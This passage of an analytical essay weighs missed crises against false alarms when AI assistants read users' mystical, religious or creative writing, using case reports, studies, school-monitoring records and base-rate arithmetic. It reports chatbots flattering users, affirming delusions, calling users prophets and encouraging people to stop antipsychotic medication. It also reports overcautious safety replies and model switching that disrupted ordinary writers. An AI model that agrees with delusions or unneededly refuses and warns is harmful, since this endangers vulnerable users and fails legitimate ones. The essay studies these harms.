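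Among the patients whom doctors examined, lost sleep is the warning sign with the best support. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) lists another published case, a 41-year-old man with AI-themed delusions who had been sleeping very little. Sleep is also easy to ask about without questioning anyone's beliefs. But only 16% of the 185 reports mentioned losing sleep. The Danish man's smartwatch recorded about eight hours a night through most of his illness, so a user who sleeps well may still be manic.

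Isolation is more common but harder to interpret, because many people turn to chatbots for company. How often it is reported also depends on who is reporting. The overall figures imply that 84% of reports from relatives and others described isolation, compared with 31% of self-reports. The form for relatives included a direct question about isolation, which may explain some of the gap. People may also not notice that they have withdrawn, or may welcome being alone. Loss of insight shows a similar gap, at 60% and 22%.

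Few cases show a user starting to treat an image as fact, but this warning sign bears most directly on creative writing. Besides the cosmology writer, one user in the chat logs talked about science fiction until they thought they were a character with supernatural powers. An assistant can sometimes see this shift, for instance when a user who has been revising a prophecy starts asking what date it will come true. It could also ask whether a passage is still part of the story.

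A sense of mission is a less specific warning sign, since artists and religious people often have one. The Danish man had the Herd, and the man who had taken psilocybin had a message for the world. The four users with missions in the chat logs were the would-be founder of a church, two who felt they had to tell the authorities about their discoveries, and one who believed they had to kill OpenAI employees. These missions differ in how dangerous they are, so what someone plans to do matters more than their sense of purpose.

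Pierre and colleagues suggest that treating a chatbot as a god may be a warning sign, although Ms. A named hers after Batman's butler, which doesn't suggest she saw it as divine. In the chat logs, one user called the chatbot sacred and omniscient. Poets have addressed many kinds of things as divine, so a single hymn to a chatbot would be weak evidence of a crisis, but the evidence would be stronger if the user also started obeying the chatbot.

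Acting on a belief is the most useful of the six signs because it shows that the user no longer treats the belief as just an idea. The Danish man went to parliament, the 19-year-old stopped drinking water, and another user in the chat logs planned a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing. But by the time someone acts, it may be late to help.

People tend to say plainly that they are stopping medication. Both the man who had taken psilocybin and the 19-year-old turned against their prescriptions with a chatbot's encouragement. *Lost in Delusion* lists two similar cases from the press, including a woman with well-controlled schizophrenia who stopped treatment after a chatbot told her she didn't have the illness. When a user says they are giving up an antipsychotic, an assistant can recognise the danger without having to interpret any creative writing.

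Some people get into trouble without any clear delusion. *Playing with the dials of belief* describes people in an expansive mood who become absorbed in a project with a chatbot that they see as hugely important, and who neglect food, sleep and other people. In these cases, it would be more useful to know whether the person is eating and sleeping and whether they can stop, because the subject of the writing is little help.

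### What a miss can cost

One of the 19 users in the chat logs died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. This was the person who believed that AI was sentient, that OpenAI was committing genocide and that its employees had to die. Nobody can know whether a different reply would have saved them. When the users expressed suicidal thoughts, chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help only about 56% of the time.

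The 185 reports describe a wider range of harm. Four mention a death by suicide, 11 mention suicidal thoughts, and five describe harm to other people. Sixty-one describe a relationship breaking down, and 31 mention a lost job. Nobody verified these accounts, and they came from people who wanted to report harm, so they show what can happen but not how often.

Missing the warning signs can also delay treatment. People who go longer with untreated psychosis tend to have more severe symptoms and to function worse later on. This may be partly because people whose illness develops slowly see a doctor later and are harder to treat. Still, delay leaves more time for someone to lose a job, frighten their family or act on a delusion. A chatbot that agrees with the delusion can add to the delay, as the cases of the two patients who turned against their medication show. Delay does not always do lasting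 damage, since the Danish man recovered without ever taking the antipsychotic his doctors prescribed.

There is much less evidence linking religious delusions to violence. Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* quotes a forensic psychiatrist in California who in one year had evaluated about 30 people charged with violent felonies. Chatbot use had intensified two of these people's delusions before the crime, and both had developed messianic beliefs. Because everyone in the group was already accused of violence, the figures can't be used to estimate how many people with messianic beliefs become violent. The great majority of people who write about a messiah presumably never hurt anyone.

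Two cases are enough to justify asking about a plan when the writer of a messianic message names a real person, a place or a time, the kind of detail that made version C alarming.

### Nobody has studied the writers who stayed well

Every sample here consists of people who came to harm or were already psychiatric patients. To judge how much a sign should worry an assistant, researchers would also need to know how often it appears among people who write mystical text with a chatbot and remain well. Rituals appeared in the logs of six of 19 harmed users, or about a third. They would be a strong warning sign if only one in a hundred healthy fantasy writers and "spiral" community members had similar rituals, but useless if a third did. No published study appears to have measured how common such rituals are among healthy users.

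Some of the studies' findings also reflect how they selected their cases. Moore and colleagues left out logs that showed no evidence of delusions and developed their codes by reading the rest. They caution that the codes describe their participants and can't be used to tell delusional conversations from others. Like Morrin and colleagues, they obtained cases through the Human Line Project, and they did so during overlapping months, so some people may appear in both studies. A sign found in both samples may therefore have less independent support than it seems to.

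The warning signs may also depend on the model. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o, and the harm in the 185 reports began mainly between April and September 2025. That April, OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made GPT-4o too sycophantic (eager to agree and flatter). People who become ill while using an assistant that disagrees more often might show different signs, or the same signs more slowly.

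In a useful comparison, clinicians would rate logs from two groups without knowing which group each log came from: people who became ill, and people who are well and write prophecy, prayers or mythic fiction with an assistant. Recruiting would be difficult, since people whose conversations went well have little reason to hand over hundreds of pages of private writing. AI companies already hold such conversations, and Moore and colleagues ask them to share anonymised data with independent researchers, including worrying patterns of use "that didn't result in reported harm".

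## What does a false alarm do to a writer or believer?

The harm a false alarm does depends on what it sets off, though that harm can look minor next to a missed crisis, which can end in hospital or death. A writer who is well might get an unwanted helpline number, a different model halfway through a chapter, a hint that they are ill, a call to the principal's office or a visit from the police. The evidence on the first three is mostly testimony from people who were annoyed enough to write about it. For the last two, there are school records and court judgments.

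### An unwanted helpline notice

The argument for a brief notice is that a well person can skip a phone number in a second or two, and a person in danger might call it. If the assistant also answers the poet's question about line three, the poet has lost almost nothing.

Showing people the details of a crisis line has a real but limited benefit. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) notes that only a minority of people call a crisis line when its details appear during an online search about suicide.

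Nobody seems to have measured how poets or believers react to a notice they don't need. The nearest evidence is from Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026). *Beyond the Single Turn* surveyed 32 people who use chatbots for emotional support and 21 mental health professionals. Both groups rated examples of chatbots refusing to engage with someone's request or steering the person elsewhere. On a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful, users averaged 3.64 and professionals 4.07, both close to neutral. With so few people and such varied answers, the gap between the groups could easily be due to chance. Participants expected these responses to be more helpful in the long term (4.07) than in the first few hours (3.49).

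These ratings may make notices look worse than they are. The researchers drew their examples from news reports and Reddit, where people mostly describe bad experiences. The examples were also refusals, which are much harsher than a phone number beneath a full answer. Only 13 of the 32 users had met a refusal themselves while seeking support.

Repetition seems to irritate people more than the notice itself. One person quoted in *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), a study of people who had turned to AI in a mental health crisis, complained that the chatbot "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline". The alarm was right in that case, but the person went to sleep without calling.

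Two papers argue that such replies can do lasting damage. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) proposes the term "abrupt refusal secondary harm" and cites users who found scripted safety replies "arbitrary" and "unsettling". *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support* (2026) describes a teenager who opens up for the first time, gets a stock referral, feels dismissed and doesn't try again. This is plausible, but the teenager is hypothetical and the users' complaints are their own accounts.

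In *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), some people with suicidal thoughts criticised chatbots' generic crisis replies, but some also wanted AI to recognise urgent situations better and connect people to human help immediately.

The defence is therefore reasonably strong for one short line beneath a proper answer, but it weakens each time the line appears. Someone writing forty elegies for a dead parent could see the same helpline number forty times, and might well have stopped reading it by the time they needed it.

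### A different model in the middle of a chapter

In September 2025, OpenAI began moving some ChatGPT conversations away from the model the user had chosen. It had announced the plan in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) as part of its work on recognising distress. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, OpenAI first described the switching as a safeguard for "acute distress" but later extended it to sensitive or emotional topics in general.

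Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement that the system decides message by message whether to switch models, that the switch is temporary, and that ChatGPT will name the active model if the user asks. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced the statement.

OpenAI had good reason to be cautious, because GPT-4o had a record of flattery and was used in most of the harmed users' chats. But a system that reacts to emotional topics will interrupt many people who are working on a poem or novel and are in no danger, because much good writing is about grief, guilt and religious awe.

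Paying users objected strongly. Nield reported in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* that subscribers couldn't turn the switching off and often couldn't tell when it happened. One wrote that adults "deserve to choose the model that fits their workflow". The dispute became part of a longer campaign to keep GPT-4o, which OpenAI removed in August 2025, restored after protests and retired from ChatGPT in February 2026. Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts from the campaign in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*. People who post under a protest hashtag are unlikely to be typical users, so the number shows only that the campaign was large.

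The most detailed complaint about creative work comes from a user of OpenAI's forum. Diana (2025), in *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)*, describes asking for a scene about a character's guilt and getting shorter, flatter prose after two or three turns. In the earlier of her Spanish examples, a character's jaw tightens almost imperceptibly during a bitter exchange. In the later one, two characters sit opposite each other with their fingers touching, and the text gives little sense of what either feels. She scored the old writing 14 out of 14 and the new writing 4 out of 14, using criteria she chose herself.

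Diana's examples show what a writer could lose, but not that the safety system caused the loss. According to OpenAI's help page, which another user quoted in reply, a note under a message may identify the model that answered, but Diana doesn't mention one. Others in the discussion thought OpenAI was switching models to save money, and one defended the switching because people had used storytelling to encourage delusions.

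Users can also be right that a model has changed but wrong about how. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) scored 2,100 replies by GPT-4o and two later OpenAI models to 14 emotionally difficult scenarios. It found that the balance between caution and engagement had changed, rather than empathy, despite many complaints that newer models had lost their empathy. This fits the idea that users were noticing safety behaviour. However, the scenarios were about emotional support, so the study can't show how users' fiction was affected.

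The Decoder reports that neurodivergent users who had relied on ChatGPT to organise their thoughts complained of overly cautious reactions to neutral statements. False alarms may affect these users more than most people, since someone who routinely writes in an unusual way could encounter them far more often.

### A hint that the writer is ill

Also in 2025, users of Anthropic's assistant Claude discovered an instruction known as the long-conversation reminder. Anthropic added it to the end of users' messages in long conversations, and some users could read it in the reasoning Claude displays before answering. Fitzgerald's *The Long Conversation Problem* quotes the reminder, which instructed Claude not to open replies with praise and to assess theories critically. If someone seemed to have symptoms of mania or psychosis without knowing it, or to show a "loss of attachment with reality", Claude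 was to avoid reinforcing the beliefs involved.

In instructions to Claude reproduced by the website Codependent AI, Anthropic gave the reminder's purpose as "to help Claude remember its instructions over long conversations" and told Claude to carry on as normal if the reminder wasn't relevant. Anthropic also says that Claude is no substitute for professional care and should direct people with thoughts of suicide towards human support. The concern about long conversations was reasonable, because several of the people who developed delusions had spent weeks or months talking to a chatbot that agreed with them.

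But the length of a conversation is weak evidence about the user's health. A novelist revising a prophecy over two hundred messages would receive the same reminder as someone who had come to believe the prophecy.

Fitzgerald calls the reminder dehumanising surveillance and says it makes people doubt their own perceptions. The article quotes a user whose long conversations all turned into discussions of how annoying the reminders were. It doesn't measure psychological harm, and its tone is hostile throughout, so it is best read as evidence of how angry some users were.

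Fitzgerald proposes making such safeguards invisible. That might have spared people the shock of reading an instruction to look for symptoms in them. But Claude could have become just as cool towards them, and they would not have known why. ChatGPT users were angry about that kind of hidden change, so secrecy would probably have replaced one complaint with another.

The co-founder of Codependent AI describes having built a relationship with a character that Claude played. In a conversation at about 3 a.m., when she says she was vulnerable, Claude dropped the character, suggested that something she relied on might be a delusion, and advised professional help. The next morning she explained what the relationship meant to her. Claude apologised and agreed that it had been wrong to treat her as ill.

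Her distress is easy to believe, and losing a familiar voice at that hour could make a bad night worse. But her account can't show whether the alarm was false. The assistant's apology is also weak evidence, because assistants often concede when a user objects, whether or not the user is right.

An assistant can raise the same concern more gently by saying that it is worried and asking about sleep, without labeling the person's beliefs. A writer who is well can answer a question about sleep and go back to work, but a suggestion of delusion is hard to disprove in a chat.

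### A report to the school

School monitoring software provides firmer evidence about false alarms, because the alarms go to people who then find out what the student meant. Gaggle, one of the largest monitoring companies, scans the writing of about six million American students on their school accounts. An algorithm flags possible signs of suicide, violence and other problems, and Gaggle's staff review the flagged writing before alerting the school.

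*Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025), an Associated Press report, gives figures from Lawrence, Kansas, where Gaggle's software alerted the school district to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues, including more than 200 that came from homework. A human reviewer had already passed the alerts, so human review alone does not solve the problem of false alarms. But officials thought more than a third of the alerts concerned something real, and they credited the software with detecting dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence.

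Creative work seems to set off a lot of alerts. *Why does my boyfriend hit me?* (Bryan and Lurye, 2025) reports that over a year in the Vancouver, Washington, school district, Gaggle flagged about 10% of all students but about a quarter of those at the arts school. Arts students may write more about dark subjects, or more of them may be struggling, and the figures can't separate the two explanations. One arts student had to see the principal because of a mildly violent scene in her short story. She said she was glad the school was being safe, "but I also think it can be a bit much".

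The harm to her was slight, but other students lost more. In Lawrence, the software deleted a photography class's pictures from the students' accounts after wrongly detecting nudity. Nine current and former students have sued. Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district sued in federal court* (2025) reports that their lawsuit alleges administrators made one student describe every image in her art portfolio, and that students took months to get their work back. The district has declined to comment on the allegations. In July 2026 a judge ordered the district to pay some of the students' legal costs, according to the Lawrence Journal-World, but that was for breaking the state's open records law.

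An alert can also expose things that a student meant to keep private. The Vancouver district accidentally gave reporters access to almost 3,500 student documents, including poems and role-play with chatbots. Some of them may have revealed at least six students' sexuality or gender identity to school officials. Durham, North Carolina, stopped using Gaggle in 2023 after hearing that a self-harm alert had led to a student being outed to an unsupportive family.

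The most serious consequences begin when a school involves the police or a hospital. In Tennessee, police arrested a 13-year-old girl over an offensive joke about killing Mexicans she made to friends in a school chat. Her mother says that officers strip-searched the girl and kept her in a cell overnight. Gaggle's chief executive said that the school should have treated the joke as a teachable moment. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 alerts over four years led to 72 cases of involuntary hospitalisation. Nobody has published how many of those hospitalisations were necessary, so we don't know how many were false alarms.

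Supporters of monitoring say it saves lives, and a counsellor in Vancouver described it as good at catching suicide and self-harm. But Bryan and Lurye found no independent research showing that it reduces suicide or violence. They also cite a 2023 review by the research organisation RAND, which found only "scant evidence" of either benefits or risks.

Devotional language is especially easy to misread out of context. The words "I would die for you" could come from a hymn, but when a comic book artist in Texas tweeted them about her cats in 2018, monitoring software flagged the tweet to the local school district as a possible threat (Herold, 2019, *Schools Are Deploying Massive Digital Surveillance Systems. The Results Are Alarming*).

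### Two student poems and the police

In the autumn of 1998, James LaVine, a student in Washington state, showed his English teacher a poem called "Last Words" and asked what she thought of it. The narrator shoots 28 people at a school, returns two years later with roses, and apparently kills himself. LaVine's mother had warned him that the school might overreact.

The teacher thought LaVine might be asking for help. She contacted his counsellor, who knew he had spoken of suicide two years earlier and had recently moved out after a dispute with his father. His ex-girlfriend's mother had also reported he was stalking her daughter. After a series of calls, a psychiatrist recommended an evaluation, and sheriff's deputies went to the family's farm. LaVine said he had no weapons and no intention of hurting anyone. The deputies found no grounds to detain him, and the psychiatrist agreed.

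The principal expelled him anyway, as an emergency measure. LaVine missed 17 days of school before a second psychiatrist, who had met him three times, recommended his return. He finished the year without incident.

LaVine and his father sued, and a federal appeals court upheld the expulsion. Judge Fisher's opinion in *Lavine v. Blaine School District* (2001) called it a close case in retrospect. The court relied on everything the school knew about LaVine, including the poem, and accepted that the staff had acted to keep people safe, not to punish him. But the vice principal had testified that he would have expelled anyone who wrote "Last Words". Under that rule, a student with no history of trouble would have missed the same 17 days of school over a piece of fiction.

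A false alarm had worse consequences for George T., a 15-year-old in California. In March 2001, eleven days after a fatal school shooting elsewhere in the state, he handed classmates a poem called "Faces" that contained the line "I can be the next kid to bring guns to kill students". In a note with one copy, he wrote that the poems described "me and my feelings". One girl left the campus in fear, and another broke down in tears when she read her copy. A third, who knew him well and had received a different poem, found it sad and thought he was calm and gentle.

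Police took George into custody at his uncle's house, where his uncle gave them two guns. A juvenile court found that George had made criminal threats and ordered 100 days in juvenile hall, which he served, according to the Student Press Law Center's *Student poet's felony conviction overturned* (2004). The state's Supreme Court unanimously reversed the finding three years later.

The court's reasoning depended on whether the poem expressed an intention to act. Justice Moreno wrote in *In re George T* (2004) that "can" does not mean "will", and the poem contained no plan. The first girl had remembered it as saying that he was "going to" bring a gun. George also had no history of conflict with the girls and had made no threatening gesture.

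The judges refused, however, to presume that poems are harmless. They pointed out that someone could write a plain death threat as a "roses are red, violets are blue" rhyme. They also said the school had been "amply justified in taking action" once it learned of the poem.

In both cases, the judges thought it reasonable for the school to find out more. Most of the harm came from what followed, some of it after people who had spoken to the writer found no immediate danger. An assistant's false alarm will usually do far less harm if it only leads to a question to the user.

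Fisher's opinion also dealt with a letter about the expulsion that the school had kept in LaVine's file. The school rewrote the letter after he returned to class but didn't mention that the concern had passed. LaVine's family feared that it would hurt his chances of joining the military, and the court barred the school from keeping it. OpenAI now has ChatGPT carry short "safety summaries" of worrying remarks from one conversation to later ones. The company limits how long they last and uses them only for serious safety concerns, which addresses part of the court's objection. But a summary that recorded a misread poem would make the writer's next poem look more alarming, unless it also recorded that the first alarm was wrong.

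### Why believers may have more to lose

A poet who receives an unnecessary warning can say that the text is only a poem, but the churchgoer in version B thinks the words came to her in prayer. Suggesting to her that such experiences may be symptoms casts doubt on her faith as well as her health.

Some believers also have good reason to distrust the suggestion. Clinicians in the United States have for decades diagnosed schizophrenia more often in Black patients than in white patients, and at least part of the difference appears to come from mistaking mood disorders for schizophrenia. A Black Pentecostal who writes about hearing God's voice may therefore be at risk of misdiagnosis because of both race and religion. An assistant trained on clinical writing could repeat the mistake. An assistant that attributed every vision to culture would make the opposite mistake and leave some ill believers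 without help, as it would have left some of the South African apprentice healers.

People often keep unusual experiences to themselves. When the Welsh doctor Dewi Rees interviewed nearly 300 widowed people for a study published in 1971, almost half had sensed, seen or heard their dead husband or wife, but most of them had never told anyone. Some may have considered it private. People who have already met a psychiatrist have a stronger motive to stay silent, because they fear being labelled. The Danish man who fell ill after weeks with ChatGPT hid his remaining delusions so that he could leave hospital.

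False alarms could make this secrecy worse. The Vancouver counsellor who praised Gaggle also said students "find a workaround once they know they are getting flagged". In Oklahoma, a girl who learned about the software stopped searching for anything personal on her school laptop, even questions about her period. Nobody has tested whether believers react to assistants the same way. But someone who shares a vision and gets a warning about psychosis could easily present their next vision as a short story, and the assistant would then be less likely to notice if they became ill.

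## How often would an alarm be right, and when is it worth raising?

The total harm from false alarms depends on how many there are, which depends largely on how few of an assistant's users are in crisis. The best-known estimate, from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), is that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users and 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. An estimated 0.15% of weekly users, including some from the first group, have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

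OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users but gave no newer rate. If the rate is still 0.07%, about 630,000 people show these signs each week.

### Is 0.07% too low?

OpenAI's figure looks low next to rates of illness in the population. Roughly one person in a hundred has schizophrenia or bipolar disorder, more than ten times that figure. Either OpenAI's system misses many cases, or most people with these illnesses don't show them in their messages, or they seldom use ChatGPT, which seems unlikely. The same objection applies to suicide, which about 5% of American adults seriously consider in a given year. Many of them presumably never tell a chatbot.

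The gap is probably smaller than it looks. Most people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder are not acutely psychotic or manic in any given week, and OpenAI counted only people who wrote something worrying. The figure could even be inflated by well people whose strange prose may have been counted as "possible signs". OpenAI warns that its estimates may change significantly, since small differences in method have large effects when events are this rare.

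Anthropic has published a similar-looking number, but it describes Claude's replies more than users' health. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude from about a week in December 2025. They found severe "reality distortion potential" in 0.076% of them, which meant that Claude had confirmed a delusional belief or provided fabricated information. The number would therefore leave out a psychotic user whom Claude answered well, and it might include a healthy user whom Claude misled.

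The same researchers also rated how vulnerable users seemed, and found severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, in about one conversation in 300. That is more than four times the rate for reality distortion, so the estimate can depend more on what is counted than on how accurately it is counted. The ratings were also fairly coarse. The scale had only four levels, and although more than 95% of ratings fell within one level of a human's, a model that sometimes confused "moderate" with "severe" could badly distort a rate as low as 0.076%.

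The study is more useful for showing that risk depends on the subject. Sharma and colleagues looked for conversations that might distort a user's beliefs, moral judgements or actions. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of this, compared with less than 1% of those on software development. Software development made up about 40% of all use, which lowers the overall average. The rate among people who send mystical writing could be much higher, particularly since in one group of severe cases, users claimed to be prophets, chosen ones or God, and Claude emphatically agreed.

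The newest figure comes from *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026), which searched Vanderbilt hospital records and found 28 patients whose chatbot use had worsened their psychosis, or 0.013% of those whose records were searched. This figure is hardly comparable with OpenAI's estimate, although the paper says it "converges" with it. OpenAI counted anyone with possible signs in a single week, whether or not ChatGPT had made them worse, whereas the Vanderbilt team counted patients over more than three years, and only if a clinician had written about the chatbot. The closest OpenAI figure, 0.01%, is a share of messages rather than patients.

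Nicholls and colleagues call the OpenAI and Anthropic rates comparable but urge caution because the definitions are broad and the detection methods differ. To estimate how often an alarm would be right, an assistant would need to know the share of people sending mystical writing who are in crisis, and nobody has published that.

### How often a flag would be right

OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that catching a useful share of unsafe conversations means accepting some false alarms, as in testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000.

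The size of the problem is easy to work out. Suppose that 0.07% is correct and that a test has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, which is better than the screening questionnaires manage. Of every million users, 700 are true cases and 999,300 are not. The test flags 630 of the true cases and 9,993 of the others, so the share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{630}{630+9{,}993}\approx 6\%.$$

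The next table repeats the calculation with a better test, and then for single messages, of which only 100 in a million are true cases. Sensitivity stays at 90%.

| What the test reads | Specificity | Correct flags per million | False flags per million | Flags that are right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A week of one user's messages | 99% | 630 | 9,993 | 6% |
| A week of one user's messages | 99.9% | 630 | 999 | 39% |
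| A single message | 99% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| A single message | 99.9% | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |

Specificity matters far more than sensitivity here. If a test caught all 700 cases with 99% specificity, only 6.5% of its flags would be correct. Specificity would have to reach about 99.93% for half the flags to be correct. With 900 million weekly users, a test with 99% specificity would flag nearly nine million well people every week.

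These results depend on the 0.07% figure, which may be too low. If ten times as many users were ill and the test still caught 90% of them, 39% of its flags would be right at 99% specificity. But if OpenAI's count missed the extra people because their messages show no signs of illness, the test would miss them too. It would then catch about 9% of all ill users, and its flags would still be right about 6% of the time.

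### How further evidence changes the estimate

An assistant doesn't have to decide on a single flag, because people usually write more than one message. Bayes' rule gives the way to combine what they write. It is simplest with odds, the number of true cases for each non-case:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\text{chance of the evidence in a true case}}{\text{chance of the evidence in a non-case}}.$$

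The fraction is called the likelihood ratio. Evidence that is equally common in both groups has a ratio of 1, so it doesn't change the odds, however strange it looks.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 2% of people who send mystical text are in crisis, and that a test of their first message has a sensitivity of 90% but a specificity of only 80%, because healthy visionary writing looks so much like writing by people in crisis. Of 1,000 senders, 20 are in crisis, and the test flags 18 of them. It also flags 196 of the other 980. Only 18 of the 214 flagged senders, or about 8%, are therefore in crisis.

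Suppose one of the flagged senders then adds, "I haven't slept since Tuesday, and this isn't a poem," and that 40% of people in crisis would write something like this, but only 2% of the rest. The likelihood ratio is 20, so the odds of crisis go from 18:196 to 360:196. The first message barely justified concern, with a probability of about 8%, but the added sentence raises it to about 65%.

Evidence can also lower the estimate. If the sender had replied with a question about the metre, and people in crisis were a fifth as likely as others to do that, the estimate would fall from 8% to just under 2%, about where it started.

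Not mentioning a symptom is much less informative than mentioning it. Only about 16% of the harm reports that Morrin and colleagues analysed mentioned lost sleep. Suppose that 16% of people in crisis mention it and 0.8% of others do, which again gives a ratio of 20. If the sender doesn't mention sleep, the estimate falls only from 8.4% to 7.2%. Even loss of insight, the most common feature the researchers listed, appeared in just 40.5% of the reports, so an assistant that waited for the textbook signs would often not see them.

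An assistant can also easily count the same evidence twice. Someone who says they have been awake for days will probably also send messages at four in the morning. Treating the hour as a second, independent cue with a ratio of 20 would raise the estimate from 65% to 97%, although the hour adds almost nothing to what the person has already said. Signs of mania also tend to occur together, and a healthy novelist close to a deadline may be sleepless, excited and prolific at once. Without measurements from writers who stayed well, an assistant can estimate only roughly whether the evidence suggests a crisis, and how strongly.

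OpenAI applies the same principle without publishing ratios. It trains ChatGPT to let earlier signs of distress or harmful intent change how it interprets a later, ambiguous request, according to *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026). OpenAI found that users in ordinary chats had no meaningful preference between replies made with and without notes from earlier conversations. That is mildly reassuring about false alarms, but an average over everyday chats could easily hide harm to a few poets.

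### When a response is worth making

How high the probability has to be depends on what the assistant proposes to do. Let $p$ be the probability that the person is in crisis. Suppose that a response averts harm $B$ if they are and does harm $C$ if they aren't. Its expected benefit is $pB$ and its expected harm is $(1-p)C$, so it is worth making when

$$pB > (1-p)C, \quad\text{which rearranges to}\quad p > \frac{C}{B+C}.$$

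$B$ is the harm that the response would prevent, which is much less than the full harm of a crisis. A question about sleep won't usually stop a manic episode, so its $B$ is a small fraction of the harm the episode could cause. But its $C$ is tiny, and the threshold depends on their ratio.

Take one unit of harm to be the annoyance of a needless question. The other values in this table are invented as well.

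| Response | Harm averted in a true case ($B$) | Harm done in a false one ($C$) | Worth making above |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Answer the request and ask one gentle question | 30 | 1 | 3% |
| Contact the police or a relative without consent | 100 | 200 | 67% |

When about 8% of flagged senders are in crisis, the question is worth asking. Asking all 214 flagged senders would avert 540 units of harm among the 18 in crisis and cause 196 units among the rest. Contacting someone about all 214 would avert 1,800 units of harm but cause 39,200.

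Reasonable people could choose different values, but only very different ones would reverse the result. If the question were twice as annoying, its threshold would still be only about 6%. If contacting someone did four times as much good, its threshold would still be 33%. The exact thresholds mean little, but the gap between them is wide because an unnecessary question causes an awkward moment, while contacting someone unnecessarily can bring an armed officer to the door.

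The same comparison applies to automatic flags. If a system's flags about users were right 6% of the time, a flag could reasonably prompt a gentle question. On these values, a flag should not prompt even a gentle question if the system read each message in isolation and its flags were right 0.9% of the time.

Contacting others looks even less attractive when the assistant can ask the user a question first, because it then has to be better than asking, not just better than doing nothing. Contacting others instead of asking adds 70 units of benefit in a true case and 199 units of harm in a false one, which raises the threshold from 67% to 74%. Asking also brings in new evidence, and a call to the police can't be taken back if the next message shows that the user was working on a poem.

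The probability must also be that of the outcome the response is meant to prevent. A 65% chance that someone is psychotic doesn't mean a 65% chance that they will hurt somebody, since most people with psychosis never do. Calling the police requires evidence of danger, such as the plan in version C.

### Who decides what each mistake costs?

$B$ and $C$ have to be chosen, and at present AI companies choose them, usually without stating them as numbers. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company handles possible violence. Automated systems flag a conversation, trained staff read it in context, and the most serious cases go to a deeper investigation. OpenAI notifies the police only when it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Each stage applies a further test to fewer people, which is a sensible way to raise the probability that an alarm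 is right before taking a drastic step.

A mass shooting in Canada led OpenAI to publicly defend its threshold for telling the police about a user. On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed two relatives at home and then five children and a teacher at a school, the German broadcaster DW reported. OpenAI had banned the killer's ChatGPT account eight months earlier. Its staff had considered telling the police but saw no credible and imminent planning. O'Leary (2026), a vice-president at OpenAI, wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company would now refer the same account. The letter said OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, so that a user need not mention a target, means and time.

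This was a catastrophic miss, and the people who died had no part in the conversations. But one such case shows only how large $B$ can be. To judge whether a lower threshold would be better, we would also need to know how many equally alarming accounts belonged to people who never hurt anyone. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no baseline for judging that number (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). The number is tiny beside 900 million weekly users, but nobody outside the company can tell whether the threshold is too high or too low without knowing how many referrals were right.

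The law professor Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, argues for openness about these decisions rather than more reports to the police. Openness would at least let others check how the company weighs false alarms against missed threats. But it would not have helped the victims in Tumbler Ridge, and a government that has just seen eight people killed will understandably put a high value on the next warning.

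Companies also have their own interests. A miss can bring a lawsuit, and a California court is already handling a group of mental health cases against OpenAI together. A false alarm is more likely to bring a complaint or a cancelled subscription. These pressures push in opposite directions, and neither matches the harm to the user very well. User ratings are no better a guide, because Sharma and colleagues found that people gave more approval than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe potential for distortion. A company that used thumbs-up counts to set $B$ and $C$ would therefore reward its assistant for agreeing with users who claim to be prophets.

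*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* gives an example of how people can fail to consider how much harm an intervention would do. The article reports that OpenAI's safety researchers had thought of prompting people in marathon sessions to take a break, but weren't sure how hard to press the product team. Some colleagues thought the study behind the idea was too small and not rigorous enough, and the company dropped the idea until reports of serious harm emerged months later. Calling someone's family would require stronger evidence than a small, disputed study, but a break reminder does so little harm that even weak evidence is enough to justify it.

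Clinicians wouldn't always agree on when to raise an alarm either. When OpenAI asked experts to judge whether replies to sensitive conversations were desirable, they agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. They may have disagreed partly about what was wrong with the user, and probably also about how much intrusion is acceptable.

A deeper objection is that the people harmed by false alarms are not the people helped. The formula weighs the embarrassment of many believers against the rescue of one stranger, although the believers get nothing in return. If the alarm leads only to a gentle question, a fair answer is that anyone can become ill, often without noticing, so a writer who is well today could accept the rule in advance as protection at little inconvenience. This answer becomes weaker as $C$ grows, since few people would accept a visit from the police on those terms. It is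 also weaker for Pentecostals, avant-garde poets and others whose ordinary writing sets off more alarms, since they would be questioned more often for the same protection. A company that wanted to defend its threshold should therefore measure false alarms separately for such groups, because a low overall rate could hide a high one among them.

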